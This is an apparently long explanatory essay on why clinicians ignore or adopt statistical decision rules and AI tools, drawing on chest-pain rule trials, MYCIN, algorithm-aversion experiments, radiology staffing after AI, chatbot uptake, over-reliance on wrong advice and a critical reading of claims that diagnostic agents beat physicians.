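Chest pain is one of the best-documented cases of clinicians ignoring a decision tool. An emergency doctor has to decide whether a patient with chest pain needs a bed in the coronary care unit, where staff monitor the heart continuously. Admitting everyone wastes scarce beds, but sending home a patient who is having a heart attack can be fatal. Researchers have given doctors in several hospitals rules for this decision and recorded what the doctors did with them.

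### Chest pain in four hospitals

At one university hospital, researchers attached a validated rule to the back of the emergency department's patient forms. The 68 doctors who took part reported looking at it for 115 of 252 patients and changing one decision because of it. Doctors with more training were less likely to use the rule. Those who ignored it mostly said they were confident in their own judgment or had no time.

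Another rule, the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, estimates the probability that a patient's heart muscle is short of blood. It uses four facts from the patient's history and three from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In a large early trial it cut unnecessary coronary care admissions by 30%, and its developers expected general use to prevent 250,000 a year. Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, tested it at a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh, where doctors would use it without a research team present.

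The instrument's predictions matched the patients' actual risks closely. Its effect on admissions was less clear because doctors sent only 33 patients to monitored beds. Of these patients, 25% turned out not to have the condition when doctors had the instrument, compared with 39% when they didn't. The researchers then dropped the consent forms and random assignment, left worksheets in a dispenser and let doctors decide whether to use them. A worksheet took 30 to 60 seconds to fill in, but doctors used one for only two of the next 71 eligible patients.

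Corey and Merenstein interviewed the six doctors who had used the instrument most. None thought they had learned anything from it, and none wanted to keep it. Only one minded the time it took.

The doctors may have underrated the instrument because its 30% cut in unnecessary admissions meant a different decision for only one patient in 16. At that rate, a doctor who used it for ten patients would have about an even chance of never seeing it change a decision. Sixteen worksheets take 8 to 16 minutes, which is little time to spend to avoid a needless stay in coronary care, but the doctor who fills them in never finds out which stay they prevented.

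*What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) reports a trial of the same instrument at a rural hospital with 100 beds. Researchers gave residents, doctors still in specialist training, cards with the instrument's probabilities and took the cards away on alternate weeks. The cards made no difference to where the residents sent patients. But the odds of a patient going to the coronary care unit had already fallen by about five sixths at least six months earlier, after someone explained the instrument at a departmental conference. If half the patients had gone there before, for example, about 14% would have gone afterwards.

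By then, the residents were sorting patients as well as the instrument could at its best. The researchers think that learning about the instrument had focused the residents' attention on the facts that mattered. Other changes at the hospital could have contributed, since this part of the study compared an earlier period with a later one. But if the researchers are right, a rule can improve care even if clinicians don't use it, and a trial that starts after the training will miss the improvement.

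A third rule did change doctors' decisions while they were using it. Reilly, Evans and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of a Clinical Decision Rule on Hospital Triage*, studied a large public hospital that made a chest-pain rule its standard of care after three months of pilot testing and training. The rule uses the ECG and three other findings to place patients in one of four risk groups. Before the change, doctors sent 21% of patients who had no major complications to an observation unit or an ordinary ward instead of a cardiac bed. Afterwards they sent 36%, and all of the increase came from patients in the lowest risk group.

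Reilly and colleagues also compared cases within the second period. The figure was 38% when doctors used the rule and 27% when they didn't, which implies they used it for roughly four patients in five. The 27% is higher than the original 21%, so some of the improvement may have come from the training or from other changes in the two years between the periods. The researchers concluded that the rule had not compromised safety, but the evidence for this is weaker. The share of patients with complications who got a cardiac bed rose from 89% to 94%, but the confidence interval ran from 11 points worse to 39 points better.

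### MYCIN

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It reasoned from if-then rules based mainly on specialists' knowledge, so it was not a statistical rule in Meehl's sense. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five faculty specialists and three less experienced people prescribed treatment from the same written summaries as the program, with access to any textbook and no time limit. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one set came from a computer.

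The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and an average of 55.5% of the faculty's. MYCIN got 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member got 50, so it is fair to conclude that MYCIN did as well as the specialists on these ten cases.

No hospital used MYCIN routinely. Its developers had stopped work on it by the time the evaluation appeared, and *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book on the project, records that they never ran the ward test they had planned. They abandoned MYCIN because they expected doctors to reject it, before doctors had the chance to do so.

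*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why doctors did not use MYCIN, Stanford's program for advising on antibiotics. Studies had shown that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most were satisfied with their own choices and would have seen no reason to ask for advice. A doctor who did ask would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. The developers also had reasons not to pursue clinical use. Two of their infectious disease experts were leaving, money for extending the program's knowledge was hard to find, and they had become more interested in its flaws as computer science problems. Within five years, new antibiotics had made its advice out of date.

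MYCIN's developers had believed that doctors rejected statistical programs largely because the programs couldn't explain themselves. MYCIN could explain its reasoning, but they still judged it unacceptable. They designed their next program, ONCOCIN, around the clinic's routine. It advised on chemotherapy, and doctors entered data on a screen that looked like the paper form they already had to fill in. This took five to seven minutes and replaced the paperwork. Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of ONCOCIN in 1981.

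### Which causes had the most weight

The best-supported cause is that doctors saw little gain in using the rules. The Pittsburgh doctors said so, and the residents in the rural hospital did in fact have nothing left to gain once they had learned which facts mattered. A hospital loses nothing by leaving a rule unused if its doctors already match it, but it loses accuracy if they only think they do. The only way to tell is to compare the doctors' decisions with the rule's.

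The more time a tool took, the bigger an obstacle time was to its use. MYCIN required an hour at a terminal, which was enough to rule it out. Five of the six doctors in Pittsburgh didn't mind a one-minute worksheet, though doctors at the university hospital often gave lack of time as a reason for not using it.

Some tools also didn't give doctors the information they needed. The Pittsburgh instrument gave a percentage, and the researchers didn't tell doctors what to do with it. The rule that Reilly and colleagues studied predicted major complications within 72 hours, which is much closer to what a doctor needs to know when choosing a bed for a patient. This may be one reason it did better, along with the training and the hospital's backing.

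Doubts about accuracy were often reasonable. Doctors in Pittsburgh noticed that the instrument could give the same probability to a patient whose ECG showed a heart attack in progress and a patient with an old, harmless-looking abnormality. After seeing an error like that, they stopped trusting the instrument in other cases. Morgenstern gives examples of rules that doctors had better reason to distrust. One widely used score for the risk of HIV after a needle injury seems to have no published data behind it. In a randomised trial, six emergency departments introduced a Canadian rule for head injuries to reduce CT scans. Scanning rose from 63% to 76% of patients there, and from 68% to 74% at six departments without the rule.

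A rule's effect also depends on what doctors were doing before. In one hospital, a rule for children with head injuries reduced the share who were scanned from 21% to 15%. In an Italian hospital that scanned only 7.3% of such children, the share was 8.4% after doctors there were given the same rule, a difference that could be due to chance. A doctor at the Italian hospital would have been right to ignore the rule.

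The role of professional standing is harder to assess. In a commentary printed with Corey and Merenstein's study, the physician Stephen Gehlbach wrote that doctors eagerly adopt new scans and laboratory tests, often on poor evidence, because these don't compete with their own thinking. A formula that diagnoses better than they do, he argued, makes them question the value of their training. Meehl gave similar reasons, which Dawes and colleagues list as ignorance of the research, an inflated belief in one's own judgment and a threat to professional status. At the university hospital, more senior doctors used the rule less, which fits this explanation but would also happen if experienced doctors had less to learn from it. When a hospital trained its staff and made a rule official, 16 of the 19 doctors surveyed thought it improved care, so resistance from pride could be overcome.

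Gehlbach's other, more convincing explanation is that doctors worry much more about missing a disease than about treating someone who doesn't have it, and following most decision rules would mean doing less. A stricter cutoff can allow for this worry.

There is less evidence that legal responsibility kept doctors from using rules. Yu and colleagues left the question open for MYCIN. Gehlbach cites a study by Cummins of residents who ordered skull X-rays after head injuries. Almost 80% of the X-rays were for patients with none of the warning signs on a well-publicised list. The residents said they disagreed with the list, felt pressure from patients or colleagues, or ordered X-rays out of routine. Fear of malpractice suits was not an issue. This is only one study, and senior doctors might have answered differently. Payment has had its clearest effect in radiology, discussed below.

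### Whether refusing a better rule is wrong

Meehl, Grove and Dawes thought it was unethical to refuse to use a more accurate rule. A clinician who ignores a formula that is right more often than they are makes avoidable mistakes, and patients, prisoners or the public suffer from them. In 2002 Dawes concluded that where a well-validated rule is better than professional judgment, professionals should use it and take no part in the prediction themselves.

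Dawes and colleagues describe a parole study that makes the argument concrete. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, an interviewer met each prisoner and rated the risk of future crime. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 decisions. About a quarter of the men it released failed within a year, and none of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any of the outcomes. A formula based on the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22. That is still a poor forecast, but the interviews had contributed almost nothing to decisions about people's freedom. (The study could follow only the prisoners whom the board released, about 85% of the total, so it can't show whether the interviewers were right about the rest.)

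Defenders of rules also reject the charge that formulas are dehumanising. The cutoff for graduate applicants at Oregon could have removed 55% of the people the committee rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. The psychology department later published its formula and the chances of admission at different scores, so that people with no chance could avoid the fee and the disappointment. Some people objected, but a published formula lets applicants plan in a way that a committee's impressions don't.

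Clinicians can reply that the argument holds only if the rule is better than their own judgment, and Schriger and his co-authors found that this was rare in emergency medicine. A rule that beat clinicians elsewhere may also do worse in a different hospital, as the head injury rules did, and the doctor has to answer to the patient for the result.

Grove and Meehl think it odd to object to a rule because nobody has tested it locally, when nobody has tested the clinician's judgment locally either. Their strongest point is that a clinic already makes these predictions every day, so a trainee or a supervised clerk could count how often the staff and the rule were right over a few hundred cases. Uncertainty about a rule's local accuracy is a reason to make that comparison rather than stop considering the rule. Clinicians have a duty to follow a rule only once it has proved more accurate than they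 are, and their reply is convincing for most of the emergency rules that nobody has compared with doctors.

### Who chose the rule and who paid for its mistakes

Statistical rules did take over in some fields. American lenders began using points-based credit scores in the 1950s, and such scores are now standard for consumer loans. In the 1970s, US federal parole authorities adopted guidelines that combined a points score with the seriousness of the offence.

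In lending, who decided whether to use the rule probably mattered more than the rule's accuracy. Better accuracy may have helped, since published formulas predicted bankruptcies with 82% accuracy, against 74% for Libby's loan officers. But formulas beat psychologists and admissions committees by similar margins without replacing them.

| Setting | Who chose the rule | Who gained when it was right | Who paid when it was wrong |
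|---|---|---|---|
| Chest-pain rule left in a dispenser | Each doctor, for each patient | Patients spared a needless stay, and whoever paid for the beds | Patients with missed heart attacks, and the doctors who sent them home |
| Chest-pain rule as standard of care | The hospital | The same people, and a hospital with more free beds | Patients, with the hospital sharing responsibility |
| Credit score | The lender | The lender | The lender if a borrower defaulted, and applicants it wrongly refused |
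| Parole or sentencing score | The state | The state and the public | Prisoners held needlessly, and victims of those wrongly released |

A doctor in Pittsburgh who trusted the instrument took a personal risk for a benefit that went mostly to others. A bank's managers, by contrast, could order their loan officers to use a score, and the bank kept the savings. They also had a large file of similar decisions with a clear outcome for each loan, the kind of record Grove and Meehl wanted clinics to collect.

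That file shows every default but not which refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender can't see its mistakes against applicants. In criminal justice too, many of the errors harm people who have no say in the choice of rule. *Ethics of Generalization* (2005), a philosophy blog post, quotes a report that Virginia had encouraged judges since 2002 to use a short list of risk factors when sentencing nonviolent offenders. The state was more likely to recommend prison for a young, jobless man convicted of shoplifting than for a middle-aged woman with a job. The rule may have predicted reoffending well, but the man could not change his age or sex.

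NIJ's *The Role of Ethics in Statistical Forecasting* (2013), a page from the US Justice Department's research agency, points out that such forecasts are not new, because judges already give some people longer sentences to prevent crimes they might commit. This is a good defence of replacing a judge's guess with a rule, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should serve longer for a predicted crime. Powerful institutions can impose a bad rule and individual doctors can ignore a good one, so a reader can't judge a tool's accuracy by how widely it is used.

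### The radiologists who were not replaced

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, recalls that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about reading images from his advice, which assumed that reading images was the whole job. Hinton said in 2025 that his forecast concerned only image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI.

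Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States has about 10% more radiologists than it had ten years ago. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives counts of 34,328 in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. Most of that growth only kept pace with the population, as the number per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5. At the Mayo Clinic, the radiology staff has grown 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings.

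Radiologists stayed in demand for several reasons. They also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures, so when software speeds up reading they can spend more time on this other work. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans faster and cheaper to produce. Medicare and Medicaid, the two large US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if an AI missed a diagnosis.

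AI may also have saved less time than people expected. Suppose reading scans takes 60% of a radiologist's working time and AI halves that time. Each scan would then need 30% less work, and hospitals could handle 25% more scans with about an eighth fewer radiologists. But hospitals are short of radiologists, so the real saving has probably been much smaller. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives one reason in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026): software that flags possible abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because they have to check which flags are false.

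None of these figures measures whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do. A system could outperform radiologists on every reading test while hospitals kept hiring them, because of their other tasks, the payment rules and the growth in scans. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, adds that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes, so trainees still have to learn to read scans. Payment rules can change, and Herpfer expects the job to last only until AI can do all of its tasks. To show that hospitals no longer need radiologists, a developer would have to test AI on consultations and procedures as well as scans.

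## What makes people trust or distrust a machine's judgment

The Pittsburgh doctors who stopped trusting a chest-pain instrument after seeing it make a mistake reacted as many people do in experiments. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for choosing human judgment over a statistical rule or AI even after seeing the machine do better. Other experiments have found that people prefer the machine's judgment, and about half of American adults now use chatbots.

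### Seeing the machine make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people were paid for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory predicted how well past business students had done, using facts such as test scores and interview ratings. Before the last ten forecasts, they chose whether to be paid for their own or for those of a statistical model that used the same facts. Each of the chosen forecasts earned $1 if it came close enough to the truth.

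The model was clearly better on this task. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases, where they saw the model's results, their own, or both. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though most of those who had seen both had just watched the model beat them. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

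Two more experiments used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were about twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's forecasts still made them less willing to use it. The effect remained in another experiment that replaced people's own forecasts with a stranger's, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole cause.

High expectations probably contributed. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people actually got about two. Participants also thought people were better than models at learning from mistakes, so they may have seen the model's errors as permanent and their own as fixable. If so, calling a system superhuman may make its first visible mistake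 more damaging to trust.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) asked 288 people to predict school students' results on a mathematics test. They told everyone that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the people who could use the model only by accepting its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

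A later experiment with 816 people varied how far they could move the forecasts.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

A change of two percentiles barely alters a forecast, so having some control seems to matter more than how much control people have. People who could make small changes were also more accurate than those who could make none, because more of them used the model.

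Letting people overrule a model can make them much more willing to use it without making their forecasts more accurate. In the airline task, 77% of people chose the model when they could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount, compared with 47% when they could not change any. The two groups were about equally accurate, partly because people who overruled the model often changed its forecasts by a lot.

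### When people prefer the machine

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a revised estimate. The weight on advice is

(revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of other people. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, people gave the estimate an average weight of 0.45 when they were told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from other people. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with other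 people's.

Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses. The advice was identical, so people trusted it more only because it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The same thing happened when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether two strangers would find each other attractive. Logg and her colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to give more weight to human advice.

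People still gave the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had used 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one of those people. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5 on one other person's estimate and almost 1 on the average of 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34.

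Experts took less advice of any kind. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 people online and 70 US national security professionals, including the chance that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The online group gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. When given the algorithm's advice, the professionals were less accurate than the online group. But accuracy was measured on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was poor. It put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack at 12%, and the sanctions happened. With different questions, the professionals' caution might have looked wiser.

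These experiments are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg's participants did not see the algorithm's past performance, and participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to start out fairly willing to trust a machine and become less willing once they see it make mistakes. They are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues asked people to choose which forecast would determine their pay, 88% chose the algorithm's over a stranger's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

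*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, attributes much of the remaining disagreement to how people see the task. People preferred AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need for personal treatment. In all other cases they preferred people, by half a standard deviation. According to MIT Sloan, forecasting a product's sales is one task for which people tend to prefer AI. Seeing a model make mistakes would make people think it less capable, which fits the 2015 results.

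The aversion also seems to be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined two decades of experiments with 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, which was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies.

### What patients and colleagues think

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use health care from an AI than from a person, and would pay less for it. The paper traced this to "uniqueness neglect", the fear that a machine will overlook what is special about a patient. Allport made a similar objection to statistics in 1942. The paper reported that the resistance was stronger in people who considered themselves more unusual than others, and that it disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when the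 patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

People's resistance to medical AI depends partly on how accurate it is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of these studies, in which people rated their preference between two providers from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no preference. People leaned towards the human when the two were equally accurate, but when the AI was more accurate, the average ratings ran from 4.6 to 6.0 in its favour. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that resistance is one consideration among several, so a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh it. Patients choosing a clinic, however, seldom have comparable accuracy figures for the AI and the human.

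Doctors also lose standing when they use a machine. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), students, clinic patients and medical students read about a doctor who worked with or without a computer aid. In all four experiments, readers rated the unaided doctor highest for diagnostic ability. In a later study described by ECRI's *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013), doctors who consulted colleagues got better ratings than those who used a computer aid, so people were not objecting to doctors seeking help. When the result was bad, though, patients were less likely to blame a doctor who had used the aid.

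People still think slightly less of doctors who use modern AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed fictional advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 US adults. Readers found a doctor slightly less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the advertisement mentioned AI, even for administrative work. On a five-point scale, their willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.32 when it mentioned administrative AI and 3.16 when it mentioned diagnostic AI.

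Other clinicians were harsher. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital system, to read one of three versions of a case about a doctor treating a patient with diabetes.

| How the doctor in the case worked | Clinical skill (1–7) | Overall competence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
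| Without AI | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| Used AI to check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| Used AI as the main decision tool | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The same clinicians rated AI as useful for accuracy, though only slightly above the middle of the scale (4.30 out of 7). They were volunteers from one hospital system, reached through a mailing list of about 4,000, and they answered in 2024, so attitudes may have softened since. They could also reasonably suspect that a doctor who depends on AI has weaker skills without it. But the ratings give doctors a reason to avoid a tool, or to hide that they use one, whether or not it helps patients.

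### Why chatbots spread anyway

Doctors have nevertheless adopted AI quickly. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians in its survey use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026) gives 72% for the same survey, with a larger sample, which is still a large increase.

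The public has also taken up AI quickly. In June 2026, 51% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use AI chatbots. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) found that 32% turn to AI for health information and advice. A Gallup survey reported by West Health (2026) found that one in four adults did so in late 2025. The two health polls asked different questions, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

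Evidence about effects on patients' health has come more slowly, and the Kenyan trial found no clear reduction in treatment failures. Accuracy can't fully explain the contrast with older tools either, because doctors ignored rules that had done well in trials.

Ease of use is an obvious explanation, but it can't be enough on its own. MYCIN made doctors answer a series of typed questions, while a chatbot accepts an ordinary sentence or a pasted note. *Acceptance and Use of Generative AI in Clinical Rehabilitation* surveyed 264 US rehabilitation professionals and found that most considered generative AI easy to use. But doctors left the Pittsburgh worksheet in the dispenser even though it took only a minute.

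Control probably helps as well. A chatbot user decides when to ask, can rephrase the question and can keep only part of the answer. That is far more freedom than the two-percentile adjustment that was enough in the forecasting experiment. But the Pittsburgh doctors were just as free to ignore their instrument, and they stopped using it.

The surveys best support a third explanation, that chatbots help with many small tasks, whereas a chest-pain rule answers one question that doctors believe they can already answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* (2026), physicians most often use AI to document care and summarise research. In *Triadic relations in healthcare*, a survey at a children's hospital in Boston, 65% of the physicians who replied had used generative AI, most often to write emails. Only 13% of those invited replied, and AI users may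 have been more likely to reply, but both surveys show the same pattern of use.

Most of this work doesn't require doctors to give up a judgment. In a survey described in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. So doctors who use AI to write letters may still have the reluctance that Meehl and Dawes complained about. A hospital that assumed from the 81% that its doctors would follow a diagnostic tool could be badly wrong.

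People who ask chatbots for medical judgments often would not see a doctor otherwise. HealthDay (2026) reports that 27% of recent users in the Gallup survey had not wanted to pay for a visit and 14% could not afford one. Perceived quality matters too. According to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, 65% of users in the KFF poll said one reason was that the information seemed as reliable as a health care provider's.

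Users may also rarely find out that a chatbot was wrong. Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after every practice forecast, but someone who asks about a rash may recover even if the chatbot was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. Nobody has tested whether unseen errors explain why people use chatbots, but that explanation fits the experiments better than the idea that people have become good judges of accuracy.

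### Why popularity is poor evidence of accuracy

Whether people accept or refuse a tool is not evidence of how well it works. In the forecasting experiments, participants refused a model that made about half as many errors as they did. Logg's participants gave the same number more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm.

Reports that a tool was helpful have the same weakness. Nearly all users of chatbots for health information told Pew Research Center that they found the information helpful. The health workers in the Nigerian study nearly always said the tool was helpful, although on-site physicians saw little improvement in the workers' care plans. A specific complaint is more useful than a rating. The Pittsburgh doctors could name patients for whom the instrument's answer made no sense, and a researcher could check how often that happened.

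### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. It can be the more dangerous error for people who already like a tool, because they have less reason to check it.

Take the earlier example, in which a doctor is right about 74 patients in 100, the AI alone is right about 20 and the doctor alone about four. Suppose the doctor accepts the AI's answer for a share *a* of the 20 patients and a share *b* of the four. The number of patients diagnosed correctly is then

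74 + 20*a* − 4*b*

Under-reliance is the bigger danger here because it can lose up to 20 correct diagnoses, while over-reliance can lose at most four. But if the AI is only as accurate as the doctor, and each is right about ten patients the other gets wrong, the number of correct diagnoses becomes 74 + 10*a* − 10*b*. The doctor then gains only by accepting good advice more often than bad.

The Nigerian clinics were close to this second situation, because the on-site physicians judged the LLM's advice on tests and prescriptions to be bad about as often as good. The main problem in the Kenyan trial was the opposite, since clinicians often set aside valid alerts. Training people to trust AI more would probably have helped in Kenya and done little or no good in Nigeria.

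Experience with a tool doesn't necessarily correct over-reliance on it. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments with 1,351 people. In the first, experienced participants recommended whichever option was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. Suppose a tool shortens recovery by one day for 95 patients in 100 but misses a serious illness in the other five, which adds 30 days to each of their recoveries. In total, the tool saves 95 days but adds 150. A clinician who judges the tool by a typical week will think it is doing well.

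Yang and colleagues suggest that clinicians can guard against over-reliance by forming their own plan before consulting the AI. This is sensible, and in their experiment a doctor who did so lost less standing than one who let the AI decide. But the Nigerian health workers wrote their own plans first and still accepted bad advice along with good. To recognise a bad recommendation, a clinician needs either the knowledge to see why it is wrong or a record of how often similar advice has been wrong before. That knowledge may become scarcer. *81% of Doctors Now Use AI, But Who Owns the Liability?* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 88% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey worry that AI will erode their skills. A hospital can build the record by noting each disagreement between clinician and tool and later checking which was right.

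## A worked reading of one superhuman claim

In June 2026 a team led by Jakob Kather at TU Dresden, a German university, reported on MIRA, an AI agent that works up emergency patients in a simulated hospital record system. It questions a second AI that plays the patient, and Nature Asia reports that it can choose from over 85,000 options when ordering tests and treatments. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of more than 500 real cases. On 311 cases that doctors also worked through, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and doctors still in training. TU Dresden (2026) announced that MIRA had diagnosed more accurately than the physicians.

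Five months later, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reused the four specialists' results as the human score in a new claim. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes Decision2Care, a much faster agent, which they ran on 546 emergency admissions. They put its accuracy at 84.6%, after adjusting for the mix of diseases, against 77.6% for the physicians. The paper is mostly about making an AI's decisions easy to review, and compares the agent with physicians in only two sentences. A headline writer would look for those two sentences, and the paper has enough detail to put them through every check.

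Decision2Care's model reads the patient's record so far and gives a probability for every option on a list, such as each test it could order, instead of writing its decisions as text. Fixed rules then carry out the most probable action, and order a test if its probability reaches 0.5. When the most probable action is to stop, the model works down the tree of standard hospital diagnosis codes until it reaches a single code. This takes about two seconds, while LLM agents of MIRA's type need more than 90.

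One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder. It then ordered a chest scan and reached the right diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, with a probability of 0.96. The missing gallbladder was nearly as obvious as a leg in a cast, but the model did not account for it until test results arrived.

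### The task and the facts on each side

All 546 patients had one of 12 diseases, but the physicians' results cover only seven of them: appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis, pancreatitis, pneumonia, urinary infection and blood clots in the lung. Bao and colleagues had 437 patients with these seven diseases, and 383 of them had one of the four abdominal conditions. "Diagnosing emergency patients" therefore mostly means telling apart a few causes of abdominal pain. In the system's favour, it had to choose from all the hospital codes, so it could not reach a diagnosis by ruling out six diseases on a list of seven.

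A wider range of diagnoses makes the job much harder. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, built a test from 9,302 chest-pain admissions at the same hospital without selecting them by diagnosis. It takes 94 diagnoses to cover half of those patients. The best of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was right about half the time. The models and the grading also differ between the two studies, so the range of diagnoses can't explain the whole drop. On this check, the claim holds for patients who have one of seven common diseases.

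The two sides also didn't start with the same information. Decision2Care had the patient's written history from the beginning, while the physicians had to get it by questioning the simulated patient. A physician who forgot to ask about something lacked information that the system already had. When Bao and colleagues withheld the history, the system's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 59.4%. MIRA had to ask its own questions, so its comparison with the same physicians was fairer on this point.

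Some of the system's accuracy also comes from radiologists, because it reads their reports and not the images. Among patients who had a CT report, its accuracy fell by 24 percentage points when the report was removed. In one patient with pancreatitis, an ultrasound report described the findings as compatible with an inflamed gallbladder, and the system repeated that as its diagnosis. The system and the clinicians had different inputs, and the difference probably favoured the system.

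### The physicians and the answer key

The four physicians were board-certified, meaning they had passed the exams in their specialties, and they diagnosed 225 of 290 patients correctly. They are a much more relevant baseline than students or trainees. But there were only four of them, and Bao and colleagues reused their scores instead of comparing the physicians with the machine case by case.

They did adjust for the mix of diseases. On its own patients with the seven diseases, Decision2Care was right about 87% of the time. The physicians' sample contained more of the diseases on which it was less accurate, and matching that mix brought its score down to 84.6%. Comparing the paper's headline accuracy of 86.5% with the physicians' 77.6% would give a lead of about nine points instead of seven.

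The physicians may also have had easier cases. Bao and colleagues excluded admissions whose history gave away the diagnosis. If the physicians' sample still included some of these, the machine's true lead is larger than it appears. The physician baseline is relevant, but it is small and comes from a different study.

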